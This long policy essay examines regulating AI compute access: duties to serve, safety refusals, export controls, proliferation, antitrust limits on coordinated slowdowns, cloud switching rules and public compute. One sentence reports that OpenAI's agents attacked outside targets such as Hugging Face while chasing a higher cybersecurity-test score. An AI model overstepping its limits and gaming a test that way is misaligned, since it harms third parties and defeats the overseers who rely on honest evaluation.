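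The chlorine ruling is weaker support for a duty to serve AI developers than it first appears. Regulators knew what chlorine does and could write rules for tank cars and routes. Any danger from a training run comes from the finished model, and nobody can be sure beforehand what that model will be able to do. The Board could also rely on two agencies with detailed safety rules, but no American agency has comparable rules for training runs. Without such rules, a provider's refusal might be the only thing that stops a reckless developer.

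### Who may refuse a customer?

A compute provider's private refusal to serve a customer on safety grounds is a weak safeguard. The customer can go to another provider, which may need the money more and may never learn why the first one refused. The provider's idea of danger may also be self-serving or vague. Elon Musk, for example, warned Anthropic about harming humanity but named no standard and no one to hear an appeal. If access to compute were regulated, authorities could require every provider to keep the same records and report its safety refusals. They would then know about a developer that had tried four cloud providers in a month.

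Lawmakers could combine access with safety in at least three ways.

| | Service to everyone | Service on published safety conditions | Service to licensed developers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the conditions | The legislature, through general law | A safety regulator | A licensing agency |
| What the provider checks | Identity, payment and legal bans | Those, plus evidence that the customer meets the conditions | The licence |
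| Where a refused customer appeals | The access regulator | An independent panel with technical staff | The agency, then the courts |
| Main danger | A reckless customer keeps its compute until an authority acts | The provider uses safety checks to delay a rival | Officials or established developers keep newcomers out |

**Service to everyone** is closest to railway law. It would work well only if the authorities could act fast. If they needed two weeks to get an order against a dangerous three-month run, the developer would complete another 15% of the run in that time.

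Licensing avoids that delay, because an agency examines the developer before it gets any compute. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could withhold compute above a threshold until a developer had the necessary approvals. With a single licence, a start-up would also not need a separate safety review at every cloud provider. But the agency would have to judge a new developer mostly on its plans. It would also control entry to the industry, which would create the same danger of capture as in trucking. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026, developers might reasonably fear losing a licence for political reasons.

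Published conditions on access seem the most workable choice, as long as a provider can verify that customers meet them. The regulator might require a proven legal identity, an outside security assessment, notice of any run above a threshold and a testing plan filed with the regulator. The provider would confirm that the customer had met these requirements without judging whether its research was wise. If the provider saw signs of a serious breach, it could pause the work, but would have to give written reasons at once and defend them before the panel within days.

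Safety makes a good pretext because outsiders find safety claims hard to dispute. AT&T cited safety to defend its couplers, and Google cited it to defend refusing Enel's app. A cloud provider with its own lab could demand a rival's research plans for a safety review, take three months to read them, and let its own researchers learn from them. Heim and colleagues want providers to be able to ask customers to explain suspicious activity, as banks do, but banks seldom compete with the customers they question.

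An independent assessor could read the sensitive documents and tell the provider only whether the customer had passed. The provider's own lab should have to pass the same assessment, which would discourage the provider from lobbying for needlessly harsh conditions. AT&T's couplers posed much the same problem, and the FCC solved it with technical standards.

The regulator could also make unjustified pauses expensive. Suppose a provider that pauses a customer's run has to keep the accelerators idle until the panel decides, and can charge for that time only if it had reasonable grounds for suspicion. With 35,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, an unjustified pause would cost the provider about $2.5 million a day. Reasonable grounds should be enough even if the suspicion proves wrong. Otherwise the provider might let a dangerous run continue to avoid losing that revenue.

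### Developers below the thresholds

New developers may fall outside most American rules for frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, both place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

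The revenue test would exempt a start-up that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing yet. California still requires smaller companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious incidents and publish basic information about a new model. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that to train, so a skilled newcomer might reach the frontier without triggering even these lighter duties.

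The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments from September, leaves out newcomers because it binds only the companies that sign. To carry out the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Amazon and Microsoft, which hold many of the records on other companies' training runs, are not among the six.

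An access rule could close part of this gap if the regulator applied the states' main duties to anyone who rents a block big enough for frontier training, regardless of revenue. States exempt small companies because compliance is expensive, but a developer that can spend $175 million on a single run can afford an audit. A condition based on block size would also cover efficient developers whose runs stay below 10²⁶ operations, though it would include some large users with harmless projects.

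Conditions on renting compute would not apply to a developer that uses its own cluster. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI used about half of the five leading developers' compute and got nearly all of it from within their own corporate groups. If only outside customers faced checks, developers with their own compute would gain another advantage over their rivals. Strict checks might also lead large customers to build their own data centres, where a regulator would see less.

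Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies compute to itself as a provider, so that it could not avoid the rules by claiming to have no customers. The rules would then apply, but the people keeping the records would work for the same company as the people training the model. Outside auditors could compare those records with power use and chip purchases. The White House commitments will bring auditors into Google, Meta and SpaceX, but whether those auditors examine training records will depend on standards that nobody has published yet.

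Structural separation would do more to put an outsider in this position than a duty to serve would, because DeepMind would have to rent compute from an independent cloud company with its own records. But a law like Ramzanali's draft would still not cover Meta's private clusters.

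## Effects on proliferation and racing

A developer that passes every safety check still adds to the number of organisations that can build a frontier model. Proliferation here means growth in the number of actors able to build or run dangerous models. The argument that mandated access would speed it up has four premises:

1. Scarce compute now keeps some actors from the frontier.
2. A right of access would lift that limit.
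3. Screening customers would not fully replace it.
4. More frontier developers mean more misuse, theft or haste.

### How far behind are the followers?

Compute does not appear to decide who can reach the frontier, because some companies with little of it are not far behind. Chinese companies had only about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet one of them, Moonshot, makes the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts it about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of capabilities.

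*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Comparisons with released models also leave out any models that the leading developers have not yet released.

A few months is a substantial lead when progress is this fast. The evaluation group METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* At that rate, a model three months behind can handle tasks about 60% as long as the leader's, and a model nine months behind about a fifth as long.

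Still, the gap is smaller than you would expect from the difference in compute. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, called it "surprising" that closed models had not pulled further ahead. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed labs could gain a clearer advantage by training directly on feedback from their users.

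Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may explain part of this. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

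If the official is right, followers depend more on access to leading models than to leading clusters. A follower that buys ten billion tokens of a model's output at $25 per million pays $250,000, while a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $175 million. The follower still has to train its own model, but the text can spare it many failed experiments. A duty to rent out compute would not make this kind of distillation easier, but a duty to serve everyone through an API might, if it stopped developers from cutting off customers they suspected of it.

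Compute scarcity therefore delays followers by months, not years. It may have a greater effect on who leads, because a company cannot overtake its rivals just by copying them.

### Training a model and running one

Scarce compute excludes a fairly narrow group of actors from training. A criminal gang cannot spend $175 million on a training run, and a right to rent at the market price would not change that. A large state can build its own cluster. An access rule would mainly help those in between, such as well-funded start-ups, mid-sized countries and companies that suppliers have turned away.

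How many of them would reach the frontier depends on how the regulator divides the compute. In the earlier example of a country with a million accelerators, the auction brought none of them to the frontier. The reserve for small developers dispersed power more, but it also enabled five more organisations to build a dangerous model.

Running a downloaded model takes far less compute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would rent eight H100s for about two days, which almost any business can already do.

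Compute limits how many copies of a model an attacker can run. The new American rule on remote access requires a licence at roughly 760 H100s. If serving is a tenth as efficient as training, that many chips could produce about 150,000 tokens a second with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, enough to run 3,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The same chips would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

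A compute limit that stops someone from training a frontier model could still let them run thousands of agents. Lawmakers who want to prevent large-scale misuse of downloaded models need to monitor rentals much smaller than a frontier cluster. An access rule that covered only large blocks of compute would have little effect on this risk, but one that covered small rentals could increase it if providers had to prove wrongdoing before closing a suspicious account.

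### Export controls and rented chips

Scarcity of compute is a poor substitute for screening customers, because it excludes a careful university while admitting any company with enough money and the right contacts. But a customer that passes every check can still publish the finished model for anyone to download, so access conditions would have to cover the model's release and security as well as the rental of compute.

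Export controls are the most developed form of screening by country. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to ship the most powerful accelerators to China. In January 2026 it dropped its presumption of denial for chips at about the level of Nvidia's H200, a generation older than Blackwell, and began reviewing applications case by case. These controls were designed for goods that cross a border. Renting a chip in another country moves only data, so Chinese companies could often legally rent chips abroad that they could not import.

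The department's November 2026 rule on remote access addresses this by requiring a licence for overseas data centres. A duty to serve every customer, without exceptions, would require a data centre to accept a customer that another law required it to refuse. An access law would have to give way to the export rules and define its own exclusions for data centres inside the United States.

Exclusions by nationality, ownership and use would each cover different customers. A ban on Chinese nationals would exclude a Chinese researcher at a London start-up but admit a Singaporean company with a Chinese parent. An ownership test would exclude that company, unless the parent hid its stake or worked through an independent middleman. A ban on military or weapons-related use would cover customers from any country, but a provider can rarely tell what a customer's model is for. The law would probably need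 all three exclusions, and would probably also have to make customers who sublet compute apply them.

Providers would also have reason to refuse too many customers. Suppose serving a prohibited customer brings a $100 million penalty, while wrongly refusing a lawful one costs $1 million. A provider that considered only those costs would reject anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being prohibited. That could exclude many legitimate foreign start-ups, and a provider with its own lab would not mind turning away potential competitors. The government could prevent this by clearing customers in advance and protecting providers that relied on its decision in good faith.

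### Would more developers mean more danger?

Each additional developer gives thieves another target. If five developers each have a 2% chance of losing a frontier model to theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is nearly 10%. Adding five newcomers with worse security, at 5% each, raises it to about 30%. These percentages are invented and assume that thefts are independent, but it is hard to dispute that more developers would increase the risk. The harm from a theft depends on how soon a similar model becomes available for download. If that takes three months, the thief gains only a short head start.

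Misuse and accidents depend more on how developers behave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safeguards, testing and the willingness to hold a model back matter enormously when many actors can build powerful AI. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, while trying to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Keeping start-ups away from compute would not have prevented those attacks, because OpenAI is an established company.

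More competition might even reduce the risk, a view that Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* attributes to Europe's top competition enforcer. If customers care about safety and can see the difference, a careful newcomer could take business from a careless leader. But customers may not notice a danger that falls mostly on other people, and a newcomer short of money has a strong reason to release its model early. The premise that more developers mean more danger is probably right about theft, and plausible but less certain about haste.

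### Agreeing on a slower pace

Haste is partly a coordination problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. Felstead cites a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

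An access rule could make a slowdown harder to sustain by adding developers at the frontier, because a small group may find it easier to cooperate. Five developers form ten pairs that must trust or check each other, and ten developers form 45. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, and one defection makes the others give up. The agreement would hold 77% of the time with five developers and 60% of the time with ten.

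This argument assumes that the leaders can slow down without worrying about competitors. With an open-weight model three months behind, Moonshot could catch up with American companies or pass them if they halted for six months. But if Moonshot depends heavily on distillation, a halt would slow it too, because it would have no better outputs to copy. Amodei thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants talks with China while the United States keeps its export controls.

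Newcomers who rent compute may also be easier to include in an agreement than companies that own it, because their cloud provider can observe large training runs. Ten developers renting from three externally audited clouds could be easier to verify than five with private clusters.

### An exemption for safety or a cartel?

An agreement to slow down could be illegal in the United States. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause looks like such a restriction, because rivals would be agreeing on when to develop products.

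Courts may not accept safety as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might view catastrophic AI risks more sympathetically, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to test this in court, since plaintiffs could sue for triple damages.

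The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a developer stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Letting each company decide for itself whether to stop would create little legal risk but give little assurance that any would. Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement. But the provisions that make a pause credible, such as mutual notice, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

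The dispute became public in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, then common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

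AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to carry out a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", a business term for building a barrier against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Some senators had been more receptive, and earlier in the year had secured a narrow exemption in a draft of the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

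A lawsuit followed within ten days of Amodei's essay. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, which may have harmed their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Publicly supporting the same idea does not prove that the companies agreed to anything, but it shows why their lawyers are worried.

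Critics have good reason to compare a slowdown to a cartel. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion a year on training, mainly to keep up with one another. If they all agree to halve that spending, they save a combined $20 billion a year and may lose no customers. They would save the same amount whether they acted out of fear of catastrophe or greed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should police itself.

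Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse". They instead propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Others think existing law already leaves room for such talks. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can work together on safety in several ways, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

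Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One suggested that companies describe their plans to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission and ask for a prompt opinion. The same expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Guidance would reassure companies about sharing test results or using a common auditor. It would reassure them less about a binding halt, because a federal agency's opinion does not stop states or customers from suing.

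A law requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds would avoid most of this problem, since developers that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. Amodei moved in this direction in November, when he outlined legislation that would set speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. Such a law could also bind newcomers that never joined an agreement, so having more developers would be less of an obstacle to slowing down.

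Exempting the companies themselves would raise another concern about compute. Google and SpaceX both supply Anthropic, so members of an agreement that included all three could punish a defector by cutting off its accelerators. That would make the agreement more credible, but the agreement would also let Google and SpaceX turn away start-ups that had never signed it and call the refusal a safety measure. If Congress grants an exemption, it should bar the participants from deciding together who gets compute, and leave safety refusals to published conditions and an independent panel.

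## Narrower rules and publicly owned compute

Governments can pursue some of the aims of mandated access without giving anyone a right to another company's accelerators. They can make it easier to switch cloud providers, impose special duties on the largest providers, police mergers and exclusive contracts, or supply compute themselves. Most of these measures are cheaper or less risky than mandated access, but few would provide a cluster large enough for frontier training to a start-up that had been refused one.

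### Switching clouds

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers the right to leave a cloud provider on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. It can charge only its own costs for the move, and from 12 January 2027 it can charge nothing, even for transferring the customer's data out.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google began waiving transfer fees for departing customers in 2024, partly in anticipation of the European rules. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, argue that the waivers had little practical effect. They cite a report for the European Commission that put one-time transfer costs at less than 1% of a customer's yearly cloud spending. Reconfiguring data, running two systems during the move and paying for duplicate software licences all cost more.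 The waivers also require a complete exit within a short period, but most companies move slowly and take only part of their work elsewhere.

Transfer fees matter even less in frontier training. At a typical list price of $0.09 a gigabyte, moving a petabyte of data would cost $90,000, or about 0.05% of the cost of a $175 million training run. A developer switching providers could spend far more on rewriting software for a different accelerator, and would still have to find a provider with tens of thousands of connected chips.

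The Data Act may not fully cover the largest compute contracts. Its ban on switching fees exempts services built mostly to one customer's specifications. Its definition of cloud services, like the one in Ramzanali's draft bill, may not cover a whole data centre leased to one developer. The Act also lets providers charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. These penalties limit the right to leave but protect investment, because few lenders would finance a $35 billion site if its main customer could leave without penalty after two months.

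Hogg and Bulla would rather see lawmakers address bundling. Large cloud providers run marketplaces for other companies' software and give customers bigger discounts the more they buy there. Microsoft's database and office software costs more in rival clouds than in its own, and gets more limited security updates there. Hogg and Bulla worry that cloud providers could bundle AI models in the same way, through marketplace discounts or early access. Rules against such bundling would help companies that sell or use models, but would do little for a developer that cannot get accelerators from anyone.

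### Special duties for the largest clouds

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties in advance on "gatekeepers", large companies that control important routes between businesses and their customers. On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their clouds, AWS and Azure, the first cloud services to fall under the law. The companies have six months to comply. According to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, they are the EU's two largest cloud providers, have led the market for nearly two decades, and use proprietary features that make it hard for businesses to switch.

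The designations show that a cloud provider is much easier to regulate through legislation than through antitrust law. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts AWS's share of the world market at around 28% and Azure's at 21%. Both are well below the 40% at which the Commission starts to consider dominance plausible, but the DMA does not require dominance. The two clouds did not meet the DMA's usual numerical thresholds either, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU, because most of their business comes from contracts with companies whose individual users are difficult to count. The Commission instead used a separate power to designate companies after a market investigation.

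But the duties do not include a right to compute. Kirkwood identifies two that clearly apply to clouds. Gatekeepers cannot restrict switching between software services that customers reach through the cloud, and they must let customers transfer their data continuously and in real time. She notes that legislators wrote few of the other duties with clouds in mind. One of these could still help AI developers, because it bars gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them. Amazon, for example, should not be able to use a cloud customer's training records to plan its own models. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

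The DMA's access rule requires fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, but it covers only app stores, search engines and social networks. The Commission can extend such duties to other types of service after an investigation, without new legislation. A third cloud investigation, into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in the industry, is still open, so it is the most likely way for an access rule to cover cloud services under existing EU law. Even then, the rule would not apply to Google, Oracle or CoreWeave unless the Commission designated them too, and Google owns more AI compute than anyone else.

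Britain has moved more slowly. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a cloud market investigation in July 2025 and concluded that competition was not working well, according to DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*. The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", the British counterpart of gatekeeper designation. In October 2026 the CMA was still keeping that option under review. It thought the two companies could do more to help customers switch or combine clouds, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026).

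On the same day, the CMA proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software in its *Proposed decision* (2026). That designation could address the licensing terms Hogg and Bulla criticise, but it would not cover accelerators. A cloud designation could go further than the DMA does now, because British law lets the CMA write rules for each company, including rules requiring it to trade on fair terms and not favour its own services. The CMA could in principle order Microsoft to give outside developers the same priority for new chips as it gives its own lab.

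### Mergers, exclusivity and chip allocations

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud providers had received various combinations of shares, revenue rights, consultation rights and exclusivity. They also required the developers to spend much of the invested money on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and affect other companies' access to compute.

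The study created no new duties and contained no allegations of lawbreaking. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from part of it. Merger law may not constrain the partnerships either. The CMA looked at the same three and decided that none qualified for a merger investigation.

A rule against long exclusive contracts would be more direct. It could let Microsoft invest in OpenAI and sell it compute, but forbid either company to stop the other from dealing with competitors. The rule would do little harm, given that OpenAI's exclusivity ended in 2025 and the partnership continued. But even without an exclusive contract, one customer's orders can fill a supplier's data centres, and the rule would not free any capacity for others.

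American law is somewhat stricter about chips than about cloud services. The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits exclusive dealing and tying in the sale or lease of goods when these may substantially reduce competition. This prohibition covers chips, but rented computing time is a service, so a plaintiff challenging a cloud contract would have to rely on more general antitrust law.

The Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. Officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, according to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, an account of a Reuters report. The investigation is not evidence that Nvidia broke the law. But if Nvidia did make such offers, a neocloud that preferred another company's networking equipment could have received fewer chips during a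 shortage. An order against such conditions would help that neocloud without requiring the government to ration Nvidia's output.

The department is also asking about Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face. Officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI models and a way to hurt rivals, according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. It also faces a French antitrust investigation, which was nearly finished in July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*.

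Hugging Face matters to compute mainly because developers download models there. If Nvidia bought the company and made those models run better on its own chips than on AMD's, more customers would need Nvidia. Regulators could use merger control to block the purchase or require equal support for other chips. American authorities can act before any harm occurs, since the legal test is whether a merger may substantially lessen competition.

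Nvidia has also challenged the EU's power to review small deals. In 2024 Italy asked the Commission to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies use their accelerators more efficiently. The deal was too small for the usual Italian and EU merger thresholds. The Court of Justice had just ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission cannot review a deal at the request of a country that has no power to review it itself. Italy did have that power, because its competition authority can call in some smaller deals.

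The Commission accepted the request and then approved the purchase without conditions, but Nvidia still sued. Nvidia argues that Italy's power is too loosely defined and discretionary, and that the request came too late, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025). MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026) reports that the EU's General Court heard the case in March 2026. The court's judgment is pending.

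A win for Nvidia would not affect its ownership of Run:ai, but it could keep the Commission from reviewing the next small AI purchase. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright lists seven other countries with similar powers, including Denmark, Ireland and Sweden. According to Foo, the Commission fears "killer acquisitions", in which a large company buys a start-up to shut it down, while companies regard these reviews as regulatory overreach. Both concerns have merit, since Run:ai's revenue was a poor measure of its importance, and a company that cannot tell which deals need approval may avoid some harmless ones.

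In *European Commission will rue decision not to fully investigate NVIDIA's acquisition*, the Open Markets Institute criticized the Commission for not conducting an in-depth review of the purchase, which it saw as a way for Nvidia to reinforce its dominance. But even strict merger control would leave most of the concentration in compute untouched. Google got its five million H100-equivalents mainly by designing and buying chips, which merger law does not prevent.

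### Chips for domestic buyers first

Some American lawmakers want domestic customers to have first claim on advanced AI chips. The GAIN AI Act would have required companies to offer these chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final law.

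The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule on H200-level chips included a narrower version. An exporter to China must show that American customers will still have enough supply, and its shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half of what it has sold in the United States.

Such rules rank American buyers ahead of Chinese ones but do not specify which American buyers get the chips. If 100,000 redirected accelerators went to buyers in proportion to their share of the world's compute, the hyperscalers would get 71,000. A start-up with a formal right to buy might still lack the money, building or electricity to use it. Chip priority therefore does more to slow the spread of frontier capabilities abroad than to reduce concentration at home.

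### How large is public compute?

A government can avoid the legal difficulties of mandated access by supplying compute itself. It does not have to prove that anyone has a monopoly or take anyone's property, but it needs money and chips.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers computing time, data and software. The National Science Foundation has run it as a pilot since January 2024, using machines at universities and national laboratories and contributions from companies. Its initial capacity was about 3.8 exaflops, roughly that of 4,000 to 5,000 H100s. Microsoft initially contributed $20 million in cloud credits, enough to run about 760 accelerators for a year at $3 per chip-hour.

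In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on a full NAIRR over six years. Even if all of it went to renting accelerators at $3 an hour, it would pay for only about 16,500 at a time. That would be plenty for thousands of academic projects, but it is about half the number needed to complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in three months.

CalCompute, California's planned public cloud, is at an earlier stage. Under SB 53, which does not fund any accelerators, a consortium is to design the cloud and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the state provides funding.

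Europe has gone further with its 19 AI Factories, which combine public supercomputers with technical help for researchers and companies, especially small ones. The most powerful of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia accelerators of the H100's generation. At 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months if no one else used the machine. The AI Factories' "fast lane" offers a company up to 50,000 chip-hours, about 1/1,400 of the chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ operations.

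The EU also wants to build much larger facilities, called gigafactories. *Intelligenza artificiale, dall'UE gara per 7 Gigafactory* (Bonini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 it invited bids for seven, worth €30 billion in total, with applications due by 12 November. The Commission has said a gigafactory would have around 100,000 advanced accelerators. If each accelerator were as powerful as Google's seventh-generation TPU, a gigafactory would have 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several frontier training runs at once.

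| Programme | Who owns the machines | Approximate capacity | Compared with New Carlisle's 700,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot, at its start | Universities, government laboratories and companies | 4,000–5,000 H100-equivalents | Less than 1% |
| CalCompute | Nobody yet | None yet | 0% |
| JUPITER, the largest AI Factory machine | The EU and Germany | 24,000 H100-equivalents | 3% |
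| One planned gigafactory | A public-private partnership | 100,000 accelerators, or up to 230,000 H100-equivalents | 14%–33% |

The budget for all seven gigafactories is close to what New Carlisle alone cost. If the gigafactories take two years to open and private sites keep growing at the recent rate, the leading one could by then be about ten times as large as today's. The gigafactories could still train very capable models, but Europe would need to keep buying chips to stay near the frontier.

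### Owning machines or buying time

A government can provide public compute by owning a cluster or by paying a cloud provider to serve chosen users. Suppose it buys 10,000 accelerators for $500 million, including the building, and uses them for four years. The capital cost is about $1.43 for each hour an accelerator is available. With running costs of $0.50 for each hour of use, a fully used accelerator costs $1.93 an hour, compared with $3 to rent one. Owning is therefore cheaper if the accelerators are in use more than about 57% of the time.

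Renting is faster and lets the government switch to newer chips. When JUPITER formally opened in September 2025, most of Nvidia's sales were already of Blackwell, the generation after JUPITER's chips. A government that rented could have changed hardware when its contract ended. But it would pay the provider's margin and depend on a company that might want the accelerators for its own lab. During a shortage, renting mainly moves existing compute from other customers to the ones the government prefers.

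Owning a cluster gives the government more control over security and access, but it would probably still depend on Nvidia for chips. Officials would also allocate the compute, which would give them the same opportunities as an access regulator to reward allies or punish critics. Independent peer review, which scientific supercomputing centers already use, would limit that danger for research projects. It would be harder to apply to start-ups, because scientists are not especially good at judging commercial prospects.

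Some projects combine the two approaches. In October 2025 the US Energy Department announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Blackwell accelerators that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory. Partnerships like this can reach frontier scale because companies provide much of the money, but those companies will want a share of the computing time. The government would have to secure enough of that time for public users in the contract before construction starts, when its bargaining position is strongest.

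China has tried to pool compute on a national scale. Since 2022 its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme has directed new data centres to regional hubs, many of them in provinces with cheap land and power. Local governments built more than they could use, and by mid-2025 many sites were reportedly running at only 20% to 30% of capacity. The industry ministry then began planning a network to sell the surplus. Such a network could use idle chips to serve models, but it could not easily combine different chips in distant provinces into a frontier training cluster, because the chips would spend too much time waiting for data.

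### The measures compared

The table scores each measure from –2, a large harm, to +2, a large benefit. A positive score means the measure disperses power, makes oversight easier, limits the spread of dangerous models or encourages investment in compute. The scores are rough judgements and should not be added up, because a reader who fears a seizure of power will weigh them differently from one who fears a stolen model.

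| Measure | Power | Oversight | Proliferation | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier switching | +1: customers can bargain harder, though frontier developers gain little | 0: records follow the customer only if a regulator collects them | 0: it adds no compute and admits few new developers | 0: providers can still enforce long contracts |
| Special duties for large clouds | +1: they reduce lock-in and protect customers' data | 0: current duties do not concern safety | 0: current duties give no right to accelerators | 0: the cost is small unless regulators add an access duty |
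| Control of mergers and exclusivity | +1: it can keep chip designers from extending their power, but does not stop them growing | 0: it does not change what providers can see | 0: a few more developers may find suppliers | –1: it may block some funding for start-ups |
| Chip priority for domestic buyers | 0: hyperscalers would take most of the chips | 0: it adds no checks on domestic users | +1: it slows some foreign developers | 0: chip designers lose few sales while demand exceeds supply |
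| Publicly owned compute | +1: some users no longer depend on hyperscalers, but officials gain power | +1: the public operator can set conditions and keep records | –1: gigafactories could bring new developers to the frontier | +1: public money can pay for new clusters |
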